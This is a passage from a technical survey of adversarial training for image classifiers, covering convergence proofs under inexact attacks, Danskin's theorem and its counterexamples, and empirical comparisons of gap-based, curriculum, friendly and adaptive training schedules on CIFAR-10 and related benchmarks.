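Since x₁ is the maximum for θ₁, ⟨x₂ − x₁, g₁⟩ is at most zero, and subtracting it can only raise the right-hand side. The right-hand side is then ⟨x₂ − x₁, g₂ − g₁⟩, which is at most L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖₂ times the distance between the two inputs. The worst input therefore moves by at most (L/μ)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖₂. The gradient of R changes by at most K‖θ₁ − θ₂‖₂ because θ changed, plus at most (L²/μ)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖₂ because the worst input moved. Together these bounds give the constant S.

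For a function this smooth, one update with η ≤ 1/S satisfies

E[R(θᵗ⁺¹)] ≤ R(θᵗ) − (η/2)‖∇R(θᵗ)‖₂² + ηL²δ/μ + Sη²σ².

The negative term is the progress that a good gradient buys. The other two are the losses from the imperfect attack and from the random batch. Over all T updates R cannot fall by more than Δ, so adding up the inequalities and dividing by ηT/2 leaves

average of E‖∇R(θᵗ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + 2L²δ/μ + 2Sησ².

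The theorem's step size makes the first and last terms equal, at 2σ√(SΔ/T) each.

In a revised version of the paper, Wang and colleagues thank Jiaojiao Fan for finding a bug in the original proof, but they do not describe the bug. The steps above follow the revised proof, which is correct under its assumptions apart from some misprints.

### Varying the tolerance

As printed, the theorem uses a single tolerance δ for the whole of training. Wang and colleagues' dynamic schedule lowers the tolerance from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, so strictly the theorem covers the schedule only with δ = 0.5.

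The proof allows something better. If image i in a batch has the gap cᵢ, the error in the batch gradient is at most the average of L√(cᵢ/μ). The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the squared error is at most L²/μ times the average gap. Carrying this through the sum over updates gives the same theorem with δ replaced by δ̄, the expected gap averaged over all images and updates:

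average of E‖∇R(θᵗ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(SΔ/T) + 2L²δ̄/μ.

The CIFAR-10 schedule has an average tolerance of about 0.21, which makes the floor 58% lower than with δ = 0.5. This figure assumes that every attack meets its target. But each attack stops after ten steps even if it hasn't met its target, and a target of exactly zero is very hard to meet. Late in an ordinary PGD run by Wang and colleagues, fewer than 30% of the training examples had gaps below 0.1. The averaged theorem still applies when attacks miss their targets, because δ̄ can be the average of the gaps they actually reached.

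One can also apply the theorem to only the last 20 epochs, with epoch 100 as the start. The large gaps of the early epochs then no longer contribute to the floor, but T is smaller, so the first term shrinks less. Either way, reducing any gap can only improve the bound. The theorem therefore gives no reason to start training on weak examples, and the case for doing so has to come from experiments.

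### How much the assumptions exclude

Strong concavity does not hold for the ReLU networks in the experiments. For any other network, it would conflict with the aim of training, which is to reduce the loss. If a loss is strongly concave with parameter μ, its value midway between two inputs exceeds the average of its values at those inputs by at least μD²/8, where D is the distance between them. The clean image is midway between opposite corners of the perturbation cube, which are about 3.5 apart on CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the clean loss must be at least 1.5μ.

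A model that assigns 90% probability to the correct class has a clean loss of 0.11, so μ can be at most 0.07. At 99%, μ can be at most 0.007, and with δ = 0.1 the error floor is then at least 30L². The same μ must apply to every training image, so the most confident prediction sets the limit, and the theorem's guarantee weakens as the model improves.

The smoothness assumption fails at the kinks of a ReLU network. Wang and colleagues defend it by citing proofs that very wide networks have a weaker property, semi-smoothness. Those proofs concern changes in the parameters, whereas L also limits how the gradients respond to changes in the image. The bounded-noise assumption is standard for stochastic gradient methods and is the least troublesome of the three. The theorem covers only plain updates with a constant step size, but the experiments used momentum and cut the learning rate twice.

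### Danskin's theorem

The proof assumed that q(x*) is the gradient of the worst-case loss. This isn't obvious, because x* depends on θ. It is justified by a theorem of John Danskin, from a 1967 book on max-min problems in weapons allocation.

Consider a single image, so that R(θ) is the largest loss in one cube. Suppose that the loss is differentiable in θ and that q varies continuously with both θ and x. If θ moves in the direction h, R changes at the rate

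R′(θ; h) = max of ⟨h, q(x)⟩ over all worst inputs x.

If several inputs tie for the highest loss, the adversary can switch to whichever of them gains most from the move, which is why the formula contains a maximum. If there is only one worst input, R is differentiable and its gradient is q(x*). Strong concavity guarantees a single worst input, so Wang and colleagues can use the theorem in this simple form.

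*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) drops the condition that the optimum be unique and equates the gradient of the maximum with the gradient at the optimum. It notes, however, that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact.

Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary for the case where several inputs tie as worst. It says that at any worst input x̄ with a nonzero gradient, −q(x̄) is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers R. To prove this, they set h = q(x̄), find that R rises at a rate of at least ‖q(x̄)‖₂², and conclude that R must fall in the opposite direction. That inference is valid for a differentiable function, but a maximum of several functions can have a kink where it rises in both directions. Setting h = −q(x̄) in Danskin's formula gives the correct condition, which is that ⟨q(x̄),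 q(x)⟩ must be positive for every worst input x.

### When the gradient at a worst input raises the loss

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted the corollary with a counterexample, showing that an update computed at an optimal adversarial input can raise the robust loss, whatever the learning rate. Co-author Volkan Cevher gives a short example in his lecture *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The loss is θr, with r between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 every r gives a loss of zero, so every r is a worst input. Choosing r = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so by the corollary, lowering θ should reduce the robust loss. But the robust loss is |θ|, which increases whether θ is raised or lowered from 0.

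That disproves the corollary, though at a point where training has nothing left to gain, since θ = 0 is the minimum. A second parameter gives a case where progress is possible and the update still fails. Let θ = (a, b), let r again range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be

ℓ = a + 2br + r².

This loss is convex in r, so the worst input is always at one end of the range, and R = 1 + a + 2|b|. At a = b = 0, both ends have a loss of 1. The parameter gradient is (1, 2) at r = 1 and (1, −2) at r = −1. If the attack returns r = 1, the update changes θ to (−η, −2η), which lowers the loss at r = 1 to 1 − 5η but raises it at r = −1 to 1 + 3η. The robust loss therefore increases for every positive η, although lowering a alone would have reduced it.

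The failure requires at least two worst inputs whose gradients disagree. Such exact ties are rare, because R is differentiable at almost every θ, but steps of ordinary size can still raise the loss at near-ties. At b = 0.01 the only worst input is r = 1, and a tiny step lowers the loss, but a step with η = 0.1 raises the robust loss from 1.02 to 1.28. Near-ties are probably common in image classifiers. Cevher shows that perturbations of one image optimised from different random starts stay well apart while their losses cluster, as in the restart experiment of Mądry and colleagues.

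A step that raises the loss need not ruin training. In the toy example with η = 0.1, the robust loss first rises from 1.0 to 1.3, but the attack then finds r = −1 and the next update lowers the loss to 0.8. For losses that are convex in θ, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at any worst input is a subgradient of R. A subgradient is the slope of a linear function that touches R at θ and never exceeds it. Subgradient methods with suitably shrinking steps reach the minimum even though single steps may raise the loss. Neural network losses are not convex in θ, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

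### A direction that accounts for ties

Danskin's formula also gives the best direction to take instead, which is the unit vector h that minimises the largest ⟨h, q(x)⟩ over the worst inputs. It points opposite to the shortest weighted average of the gradients at those inputs. In the toy example, the shortest weighted average of (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (1, 0), with equal weights, and moving against it lowers only a. Two such steps with η = 0.1 reduce the robust loss from 1.0 to 0.9 and then to 0.8.

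Latorre and colleagues built a training method on the corrected reading of the theorem and called it Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). Finding a descent direction requires several adversarial examples per image and a parameter gradient for each, so an update takes more computation than with a single attack. On CIFAR-10, using smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, they report that robustness rose faster than with PGD early in training and that training was more stable. On networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are the usual choice, PGD still does better, and they acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why.

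The toy example suggests a possible reason why plain PGD handles ties well. When b = 0, PGD from a random start ends at each of the two worst inputs half the time, so its expected gradient is (1, 0), which is what DDi would use. Over many epochs, random starts may do some of the averaging without extra computation. Whether this happens in large networks is an open question.

An independent test of DDi on text classifiers was less favourable. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked them in four ways by changing words or characters. The DDi model kept an accuracy of 39% to 67%, but it was extremely overconfident, which disrupts the attacks' search in the same way as the huge scores of Atzmon's image model. The paper then divided the scores by a constant fitted on separate data,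 attacked the rescaled model and tested the resulting texts on the original. Accuracy fell to between 18% and 32%, compared with 19% to 32% for a model without adversarial training under the same procedure. PGD training also lost most of its apparent benefit, so the problem is not limited to DDi.

### Updates from inputs that are only stationary

All the trouble so far arose with an attack that found a true worst input. An attack that stops at a merely stationary input can do more harm. An appendix to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives a minimal case, a network with one weight θ, one ReLU unit and a squared-error loss. The clean input is 0, its target is 0, and the allowed inputs x run from −1 to 1:

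ℓ = max(θx, 0)².

At θ = 1, the worst input is x = 1, with a loss of 1 and a parameter gradient of 2. A step with η = 0.1 lowers θ to 0.8 and the robust loss, which is θ², to 0.64. At x = 0, the slope with respect to x is zero, so the gap is zero. The parameter gradient is also zero, so the update leaves θ unchanged.

The same happens at every x below zero, where the unit is off. PGD from the clean input never moves, and PGD from a random start gets stuck half the time. Training still progresses with random starts, at about half the speed. If PGD always starts from the clean input, every measured gap is zero and training stalls at a point where the robust loss has a slope of 2.

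If the theorem applied here, a zero gap would imply an exact gradient, but its strong concavity assumption fails. Kinks do not cause the failure, because squaring the ReLU output makes its slope continuous, and the robust loss θ² is smooth.

An update computed at a stationary input can also increase the robust loss. With a = 0 and b = 0.1, the toy loss a + 2br + r² becomes r² + 0.2r, the one-pixel loss with three stationary inputs from the previous section. The robust loss before the update is 1.20. The table shows the effect of one update with η = 0.05.

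| Attack stops at | Loss there | Parameter gradient | Robust loss after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1, global maximum | 1.20 | (1, 2) | 0.95 |
| r = −0.1, global minimum | −0.01 | (1, −0.2) | 1.17 |
| r = −1, lower local maximum | 0.80 | (1, −2) | 1.35 |

Only the lower local maximum gives a harmful update. Its loss is far higher than the loss at r = −0.1, so a higher loss where the attack stops doesn't guarantee a more useful update.

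Mądry and colleagues anticipated that PGD would return local maxima. They argued that the perturbation set can be shrunk to a region in which the local maximum is the global one, and that Danskin's theorem can be applied there. Training then makes progress against an adversary confined to that region. This holds in the table's last row, where the update lowers the loss at r = −1 from 0.80 to 0.55, but the loss at r = 1, outside the region, rises from 1.20 to 1.35.

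Their main evidence was the empirical finding that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This shows progress against PGD but doesn't establish how R itself behaved.

They also argued that training will in practice never land exactly on a ReLU kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* instead states a version of Danskin's theorem for losses with kinks, using generalised gradients in place of ordinary ones. It requires the loss to be regular in θ, which rules out downward kinks like the one in −|θ|, and ReLU networks can have such kinks. Even where the theorem applies, it uses gradients taken at true worst inputs.

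### Three conclusions that are easy to merge

Wang and colleagues write that their algorithm can find a robust model if δ is small enough. Their theorem establishes less than this, because it only bounds the average gradient of R over training. This doesn't guarantee a small gradient at the final parameters, and the loss can be high even where the gradient is small.

The robust loss can be high even at a stationary point. Suppose the last hidden units of a ReLU network are off for every allowed input, so its scores depend only on the output biases. Suppose also that these biases give each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10%. Perturbations don't change the scores, so every gap is zero. No small change in the parameters lowers the robust loss either, because the units stay off and the biases are already optimal. Training is then at an exact stationary point, but the robust loss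 is log 10, about 2.3, and the classifier is no better than chance.

Something similar happens in practice. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks classified accurately after ordinary training. The lowest robust loss a network can reach depends on its capacity, and in these experiments the loss on PGD examples fell as the networks were widened.

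A low robust loss is a much stronger result than a stationary one. If the loss on an image is below log 2, about 0.69, at every allowed input, the correct class has a probability above one half and no attack in the cube can succeed. An average robust loss of 0.1 therefore means that at most about 14% of the training images have an adversarial example. This calculation requires the true worst-case loss on each image, but an attack gives only a lower bound on it.

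The guarantee also covers only the training images. R is an average over those images, and the theorem has no term for new ones, whereas the certificate of Sinha and colleagues includes a statistical error term. This matters because adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines while the training loss continues to fall. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, list robust overfitting among the pathologies of the standard min-max approach.

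Their remedy changes the inner problem so that the adversary maximises the largest score margin, which determines whether an attack succeeds. Training still lowers the cross-entropy at the input the adversary finds. Cevher presents learning curves, with accuracy measured under 20-step PGD, that show no robust overfitting for this method. However, Danskin's theorem does not cover this method, because the adversary and the model no longer optimise the same function.

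### Stationarity for both players

Much of the literature on min-max problems aims for joint stationarity. A pair (θ, x) is jointly stationary if q(x) = 0 and c(x) = 0, which means that, to first order, the loss can't be lowered by changing θ alone or raised by changing x alone. For R to be stationary, by contrast, no small change to θ can lower the loss to first order once x is replaced by the worst input for the new θ.

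Neither property implies the other. In the one-weight ReLU example, the loss is zero everywhere near θ = 1, x = −0.5, so this pair is jointly stationary. It is also a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain from a small move alone. But the robust loss θ² has a slope of 2 at θ = 1, and an adversary who could jump to x = 1 would raise the loss from 0 to 1.

The opposite case is the toy loss with a = 0, ℓ = 2br + r². The robust loss 1 + 2|b| has its minimum at b = 0, but the game has no local Nash equilibrium. Every local maximum in r is at −1 or 1, where the gradient with respect to b is −2 or 2, so changing b can always lower the loss. Alternating training between the two players would keep circling b = 0. Under strong concavity the distinction disappears, since only the worst input has a gap of zero and q at that input is the gradient of R.

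Finding a jointly stationary point can be intractable too, even though it doesn't require a global maximum. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2020 that computing an approximate local min-max point is PPAD-complete for smooth losses that are neither convex for the minimising player nor concave for the maximising player. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm. The best-known example is computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game. They also proved that any method using only loss values and gradients needs, in the worst case, a number of evaluations exponential in the dimension, the required precision or the smoothness constants. Their proof does not apply directly to adversarial training, because it uses constraints that tie the two players' choices together, whereas the cube around an image is the same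 for every θ.

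## How precisely to solve the inner problem at each stage of training

According to the convergence theorem, a smaller gap is better in every epoch. But Wang and colleagues found in experiments that a small gap matters late in training and can do harm early on, and they based a training schedule on this finding. Later tests support the claim about late training much more strongly than the one about early training.

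### The gap during training

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, using ε = 8/255 and a step size of ε/4. They sorted attacked test images by gap into 20 groups, and accuracy and average loss both changed almost linearly across the groups. This relation is cleaner than one might expect, because a confident correct prediction also shrinks the gap, which should put many correctly classified images into the lowest groups. The network probably makes few predictions that confident, since a network of this kind classifies only about two thirds of clean images correctly.

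Two further experiments changed the attack used in training. In the first, every attack took 20 steps and the step size ranged from ε down to ε/8. The networks trained with ε/2 or ε/4 resisted all the test attacks best, and their training examples had the gaps closest to zero in the last epoch. In the second, the step size was ε/6 and the number of steps ranged from 10 to 40. Robustness and the gaps changed little, presumably because twelve steps of ε/6 are enough to move a pixel across the full width of the cube. The loss in the last epoch was almost the same for all settings in both experiments, so it could not distinguish good settings from bad ones as the gap did.

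Wang and colleagues then compared the gaps at epochs 10, 60 and 100 of a 120-epoch run, using ten-step PGD with step sizes of ε/4 and ε/8. Ten steps of ε/8 move a pixel by at most 1.25ε, so from a random start, about three pixels in eight cannot reach the limit they are moving towards, even if their gradients never change sign.

With both step sizes, the gaps were clearly smaller at epoch 10 than later. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the network overfits to strong adversarial examples early in training. But the early gaps could also be small because the network's scores still change slowly with the input. The gradient g is then small, which makes the gap small however well or badly the attack has done. Dividing the gap by ε‖g‖₁ would separate the two explanations, but the published curves show only the raw gap.

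To test their interpretation, they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and left the other 100 unchanged. The final network was more robust, though they show the size of the improvement only in a graph. The share of training examples with a gap below 0.1 late in training rose from under 30% to above 35%.

### A falling target for the gap

The dynamic training algorithm turns this observation into a schedule. It sets a target for the gap in each epoch and stops the attack on each image once its gap meets the target:

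1. At the start of epoch t, set the target to c_t = max(c_max − t·c_max/T′, 0).
2. For each image in a batch, start at a random point in its cube and mark the image as active.
3. Take one PGD step on every active image.
4. Compute the gaps, and deactivate every image whose gap is at most c_t.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no image is active or the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Update θ on the resulting images.

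Wang and colleagues start the target at c_max = 0.5 and lower it linearly to zero at epoch T′, which is epoch 100 of 120 on CIFAR-10 and 40 of 50 on MNIST. For other data, they suggest setting c_max to the average gap of a batch of weak adversarial examples, such as those from FGSM.

The printed algorithm has the stopping test backwards. Its mask keeps an image active when the gap is at or below the target, but the main text and the comment beside the line both describe stopping at that point. In the last 20 epochs, when the target is zero, the line as printed would stop updating almost every image after a single step, so the network would train on the weakest examples at the stage when the method is meant to use the strongest.

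The two-pixel loss from the opening example shows the intended behaviour. The attack starts from the clean input and takes steps of 5. The loss function stays fixed so that only the target changes.

| Epoch | Target | Steps taken | Final r | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | (5, −5) | 0.21 | 1.075 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 1 | (5, −5) | 0.21 | 1.075 |
| 80 | 0.10 | 3 | (8, 5) | 0.09 | 1.39 |
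| 100 | 0 | 4 | (8, 8) | 0 | 1.48 |

Halving the target from 0.50 to 0.25 makes no difference here, because a single step already meets both targets. The algorithm takes at least one step on every image, so it never trains on clean inputs, even in the first epoch.

### Results and missing attacks

Wang and colleagues compared their schedule with ordinary PGD training and with a curriculum that raises the number of PGD steps over time. They tested the networks against FGSM, PGD and "C&W", which here means 30 steps of PGD on the margin-based loss of the Carlini–Wagner attack. They repeated the comparison on WideResNet, a residual network with layers ten times the standard width.

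| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | Fixed ten-step PGD | 66.31% | 48.65% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| 8 layers | Curriculum by step count | 72.40% | 50.47% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| 8 layers | Falling gap target | 72.17% | 52.81% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| WideResNet | Fixed PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet | Curriculum by step count | 77.43% | 57.17% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
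| WideResNet | Falling gap target | 85.03% | 63.53% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

On WideResNet, the advantage over fixed PGD shrinks as the attack gets stronger, from 7.4 percentage points under FGSM to 2.9 under PGD-20 and 0.5 under C&W. The C&W gain is about the size of the sampling error for 10,000 test images. The network's clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The small network gained nearly six points on clean images, 2.4 under PGD-20 and 0.9 under C&W. On MNIST, the gain under PGD-20 was well under one point.

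The black-box comparison measures little besides clean accuracy, although Wang and colleagues saw it as evidence that weak early examples improve robustness. Against PGD-20 examples built on another network, the small CIFAR-10 network scored 65.60% with fixed PGD training and 72.02% with the gap schedule. The two trained networks scored 66.31% and 72.17% on clean images, so the transferred attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in each case. Under the transferred C&W attack, the network trained with the gap schedule scored 72.85%, slightly above its clean accuracy.

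The tests did not include a gradient-free attack or AutoAttack, which appeared a year later. We can't predict how much AutoAttack would have lowered the robust accuracy, because among the 2019 defences that Croce and Hein re-tested, it lowered one reported figure from 66.9% to 26.93% and another only from 56.30% to 56.03%.

The WideResNet baseline raises a separate problem, because its figures match those that Mądry and colleagues had already published. Wang and colleagues state that they used the same settings, but small differences can matter a great deal. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that settings were highly inconsistent across some twenty published methods. In their tests, a slightly different weight decay (a penalty that keeps the parameters small) could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. They also cite benchmarks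 in which ordinary PGD training, stopped at the right epoch, matches almost all the proposed improvements.

An independent re-run was less favourable to the gap schedule. In *Amata*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2020) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each method. The gap schedule reached 47.75% accuracy under PGD-20, against 47.31% for fixed ten-step PGD, but only 47.70% under C&W, against 51.73%. It also took 13% longer to train. Some of the extra time probably comes from the late epochs when, with a target of zero, nearly every attack uses all ten steps and the algorithm must still compute the final gap. Stopping early on some images also saves little time if the batch has to wait for the rest. This comparison has no AutoAttack figures either.

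### Whether a low gap produces robustness

The experiment that began with FGSM used the same attack as the baseline run for the last 100 epochs but ended with smaller gaps, so the difference must come from the network. A network with a smoother loss has smaller slopes, and fewer of them change sign during the attack, so the same attack ends closer to a matching corner.

The final gaps also predict robustness less well than Wang and colleagues suggest. Late in training, over 40% of examples had gaps near zero with the falling target, over 30% with the curriculum and under 30% with fixed PGD. Accuracy under PGD-20 follows the same order, but the curriculum leads fixed PGD by just 0.1 points, and under C&W fixed PGD is ahead of the curriculum.

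Comparing training runs that use different attacks throughout gives better evidence that precision itself has an effect. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) varied the number of steps from 1 to 16 and adjusted the step size to match. Going from four steps to eight raised robust accuracy by 2.59 percentage points, from eight to ten by another 0.75, and from ten to sixteen by another 0.51. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' flat results between 10 and 40 steps. Solving the inner problem badly reduces robustness, but precision beyond a moderate level adds little.

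The claim about early training has less support. Pang and colleagues raised ε linearly from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs, which also starts training on weak examples. An 18-layer residual network scored between 48.17% and 48.48% under AutoAttack with this warm-up, and 48.51% without it. Clean accuracy barely changed. This doesn't replicate the experiment by Wang and colleagues, because the warm-up shrinks the cube instead of stopping the attack early. Pang and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy in every run, whereas Wang and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs. If weak early examples mainly delay robust overfitting, choosing the right checkpoint would remove their benefit.

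A direct test would hold the early epochs fixed, vary only the final target for the gap, select checkpoints the same way for every run and then evaluate them with AutoAttack. Until someone runs this test, a low final gap is better treated as a sign that the attack suits the network than as the cause of robustness.

### Schedules that ignore the gap

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) measures difficulty by the number of PGD steps. Training starts with clean images, then moves to one-step attacks, two-step attacks and so on, up to seven steps on CIFAR-10. It advances when accuracy on held-out images, under all the attacks so far, has not improved for ten epochs. In the main result, the network reached 65.93% accuracy under the worst of many attacks, compared with 45.39% for the same network trained with ordinary PGD.

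The curriculum alone lowered the worst-case figure to 41.09%, and mixing in examples from the earlier attacks, to stop the network from forgetting them, lowered it to 2.85%. The figure rose to 65.93% only when Cai and colleagues also rounded every pixel value to 4 bits at test time. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere and can mask gradients, so the 65.93% figure may overstate robustness. In tests by Wang and colleagues, curriculum training of WideResNet reached only 46.06% under PGD-20.

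On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, a network that had just finished the seven-step stage of the curriculum resisted six-step attacks on nearly every image. Two stages later, it resisted them on fewer than one in ten. Attacks with more steps evidently do not find all the adversarial examples that shorter ones can. Wang and colleagues add that the gaps vary widely even at a single step count in the curriculum.

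Amata, the method of Ye and colleagues, also raises the step count but shrinks the steps to match. In epoch t of T it uses

K_t = K_min + (K_max − K_min)·t/T steps of size τ/K_t.

On CIFAR-10, K_t rises from 2 to 10 and τ is 20/255, so the step size τ/K_t falls from 10/255 to 2/255. The total distance a pixel can travel stays the same. Early attacks take large steps across the cube, and later ones follow the curvature of the loss more closely.

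To save computation, Ye and colleagues treat the choice of schedule as a control problem that weighs the final robust loss against the computation used by each attack step. In an exactly solvable one-parameter model, the best schedule starts with few steps and adds more as the loss surface gets steeper. For real networks, they propose a score that takes the squared norm of the parameter gradient, ‖q‖², and subtracts a penalty for each step. A schedule is good if no other choice of step count and step size would give a much higher score at that point in training. Unlike the gap, this score accounts for the computation the attack uses. It is higher for inputs that produce large parameter updates, but those updates can still point in the wrong direction.

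The case for weak early attacks is strong if the goal is speed. Amata matched fixed ten-step PGD in 62% of the time, with accuracies of 47.62% under PGD-20 and 52.94% under C&W. On ImageNet, Ye and colleagues combined it with a method that reuses gradients between the attack and the parameter update. Training reached 30% adversarial accuracy in 948 minutes instead of 1,318, and final accuracy under PGD-20 was within 0.3 points of the slower version.

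Friendly adversarial training departs furthest from the inner maximisation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, stop PGD shortly after the network misclassifies the image. A setting between 0 and 3 determines how many further steps the attack takes. If the network never misclassifies the image, PGD runs to its usual limit. They argue that a full attack pushes images deep into the regions of other classes, where no classifier can fit both the attacked and the clean images. As the network improves, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the training images become harder without a schedule.

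An attack that stops just past the decision boundary often leaves the loss well below its maximum, so its gap can be large. If precise maximisation matters late in training, friendly training should produce less robust models. In the original tests, any such effect seemed small. A WideResNet trained this way reached 89.34% on clean images and 46.13% under PGD-20, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% for fixed PGD. With the training limit doubled to 16/255, it reached 87.00% and 49.86%, both above the results of the gap schedule. Zhang and colleagues copied the figures for the other methods from the earlier paper rather than re-testing them.

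Results under AutoAttack are less favourable, as the next table shows. Pang and colleagues ran the most careful comparison, testing three versions of the stopping rule with all other settings held equal. The other two comparisons, both for a WideResNet, come from *Dynamic Label Adversarial Training for Deep Learning Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) and *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024). The second paper's figures for friendly adversarial training come from another paper.

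| Source | Clean, fixed PGD | Clean, friendly | AutoAttack, fixed PGD | AutoAttack, friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 82.52% | 85.67–86.56% | 48.51% | 45.96–46.6% |
| *Dynamic Label Adversarial Training* | 85.17% | 87.97% | 51.69% | 47.48% |
| *Rethinking Invariance Regularization* | 86.06% | 89.34% | 46.26% | 43.05% |

In each comparison, friendly training gains about three or four points of clean accuracy and loses about two to four points of robust accuracy. When Pang and colleagues tested with ten-step PGD, the measured loss was less than one point, so a weak test attack missed most of the loss. Ye and colleagues found a larger loss in their re-run, where robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 41.34% for friendly training and 47.31% for training with fixed PGD. This is the best evidence that precision matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of precision in the last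 epochs, because friendly training weakens the attack throughout.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with a single attack step can lead to catastrophic overfitting. Robustness to PGD rises for some epochs and then drops to almost nothing, often within one epoch, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training stays high.

FGSM chooses its corner using only the gradient at the clean input. Training can therefore lower the loss by reshaping the loss surface so that this gradient points to a harmless corner. In the two-pixel example, the corner FGSM chooses does not increase the loss, although another corner has a much higher loss. A network with such a surface appears robust to FGSM but is still vulnerable to perturbations that FGSM does not try.

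*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measured how far the loss within the cube departs from its linear approximation at the clean image. The departure was on the order of 10 for WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one or two PGD steps, and on the order of 0.1 for those trained with four or more.

Robust accuracy depends on more than the number of PGD steps used in training. Ye and colleagues trained a network with two-step PGD and measured 31.70% accuracy under PGD-20 and 13.36% under C&W. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also trained with two steps, each of size 1.25ε, starting from a pretrained network, and measured 48.50% under PGD-50.

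Tsiligkaridis and Roberts looked for a warning sign that takes little computation. They again used ‖r‖₂/(ε√n), which they call the distortion ratio, but for a Frank–Wolfe attack of only two steps. The first step is FGSM, and the second moves a fraction γ of the way to the corner that the new slopes favour. A pixel whose slope has kept its sign stays where it is. A pixel whose slope has changed sign moves back, to a distance of ε|1 − 2γ| from its clean value. If a share f of the pixels changes sign, the ratio is

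√(1 − f + f(1 − 2γ)²) = √(1 − 4fγ(1 − γ)).

With γ = ½, the ratio is 0.95 when 10% of the signs change and 0.84 when 30% do. In the experiment, as few as 10% of the signs changed in more robust networks, while more than 30% always changed in networks with catastrophic overfitting.

The stationarity gap at the FGSM corner depends on the same sign changes. A pixel there can move 2ε in the direction that increases the loss if its slope has changed sign, and cannot move that way at all otherwise. The normalised gap c(x)/(ε‖g‖₁) is therefore twice the changed pixels' share of the total absolute slope. If those pixels have average slopes, the normalised gap is 0.2 when 10% of the signs change and 0.6 when 30% do. The distortion ratio counts the changes without weighting them by slope, so rescaling the loss does not affect it.

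In a 30-epoch FGSM run at ε = 8/255, robustness peaked at epoch 15 and began to collapse around epoch 23, and the distortion fell with it. The two-step attack fooled the network on only 16% of images at that point, so its success rate would have been a poor warning sign.

### Choosing the step count from the distortion

The training method of Tsiligkaridis and Roberts uses this signal to set the number of steps K. In the first few batches of each epoch, it runs the two-step attack and averages the distortion ratio. If the average exceeds a threshold r (here a number, not the perturbation), the method halves K for the rest of the epoch, because the slopes keep their signs and extra steps would end near the same corner. Otherwise it increases K by two. K stays between one and a fixed maximum. The method sets K once per epoch for all images, whereas the gap schedule sets the number of steps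 for each image separately.

They fine-tuned pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 78.38% | 40.64% | 35.97% | 11.1 |
| Adaptive, r = 0.865 | 83.31% | 45.81% | 41.80% | 11.5 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.42% | 48.50% | 44.12% | 15.3 |
| Adaptive, r = 0.900 | 82.34% | 49.67% | 45.09% | 16.9 |
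| PGD, 5 steps | 82.46% | 49.88% | 45.46% | 28.3 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 82.31% | 50.11% | 45.38% | 49.8 |

The adaptive method comes within 0.3 points of ten-step PGD under AutoAttack in about a third of the training time. Much of that saving comes from using few steps, since two-step PGD is slightly faster still and only about a point behind. On CIFAR-100, two-step PGD does better than the adaptive method under AutoAttack (21.99% against 21.64%) with nearly equal training time. The number of steps matters more at ε = 16/255, where two-step PGD reaches 16.49% on CIFAR-10 and ten-step PGD reaches 22.62%.

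Single-step methods have improved since then. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) presents DDG, a single-step method that reaches 59.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50 and 59.48% under APGD. Its accuracy under PGD-10 falls only from 60.44% at the best checkpoint to 59.70% at the last, so training does not collapse. It outperforms two established multi-step methods with about a tenth of the computation. These results suggest that a network can become robust without a precise solution to the inner problem at any stage of training, although they come from gradient attacks, which can overestimate robustness when gradients are masked.

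### Policies trapped by the strongest adversary

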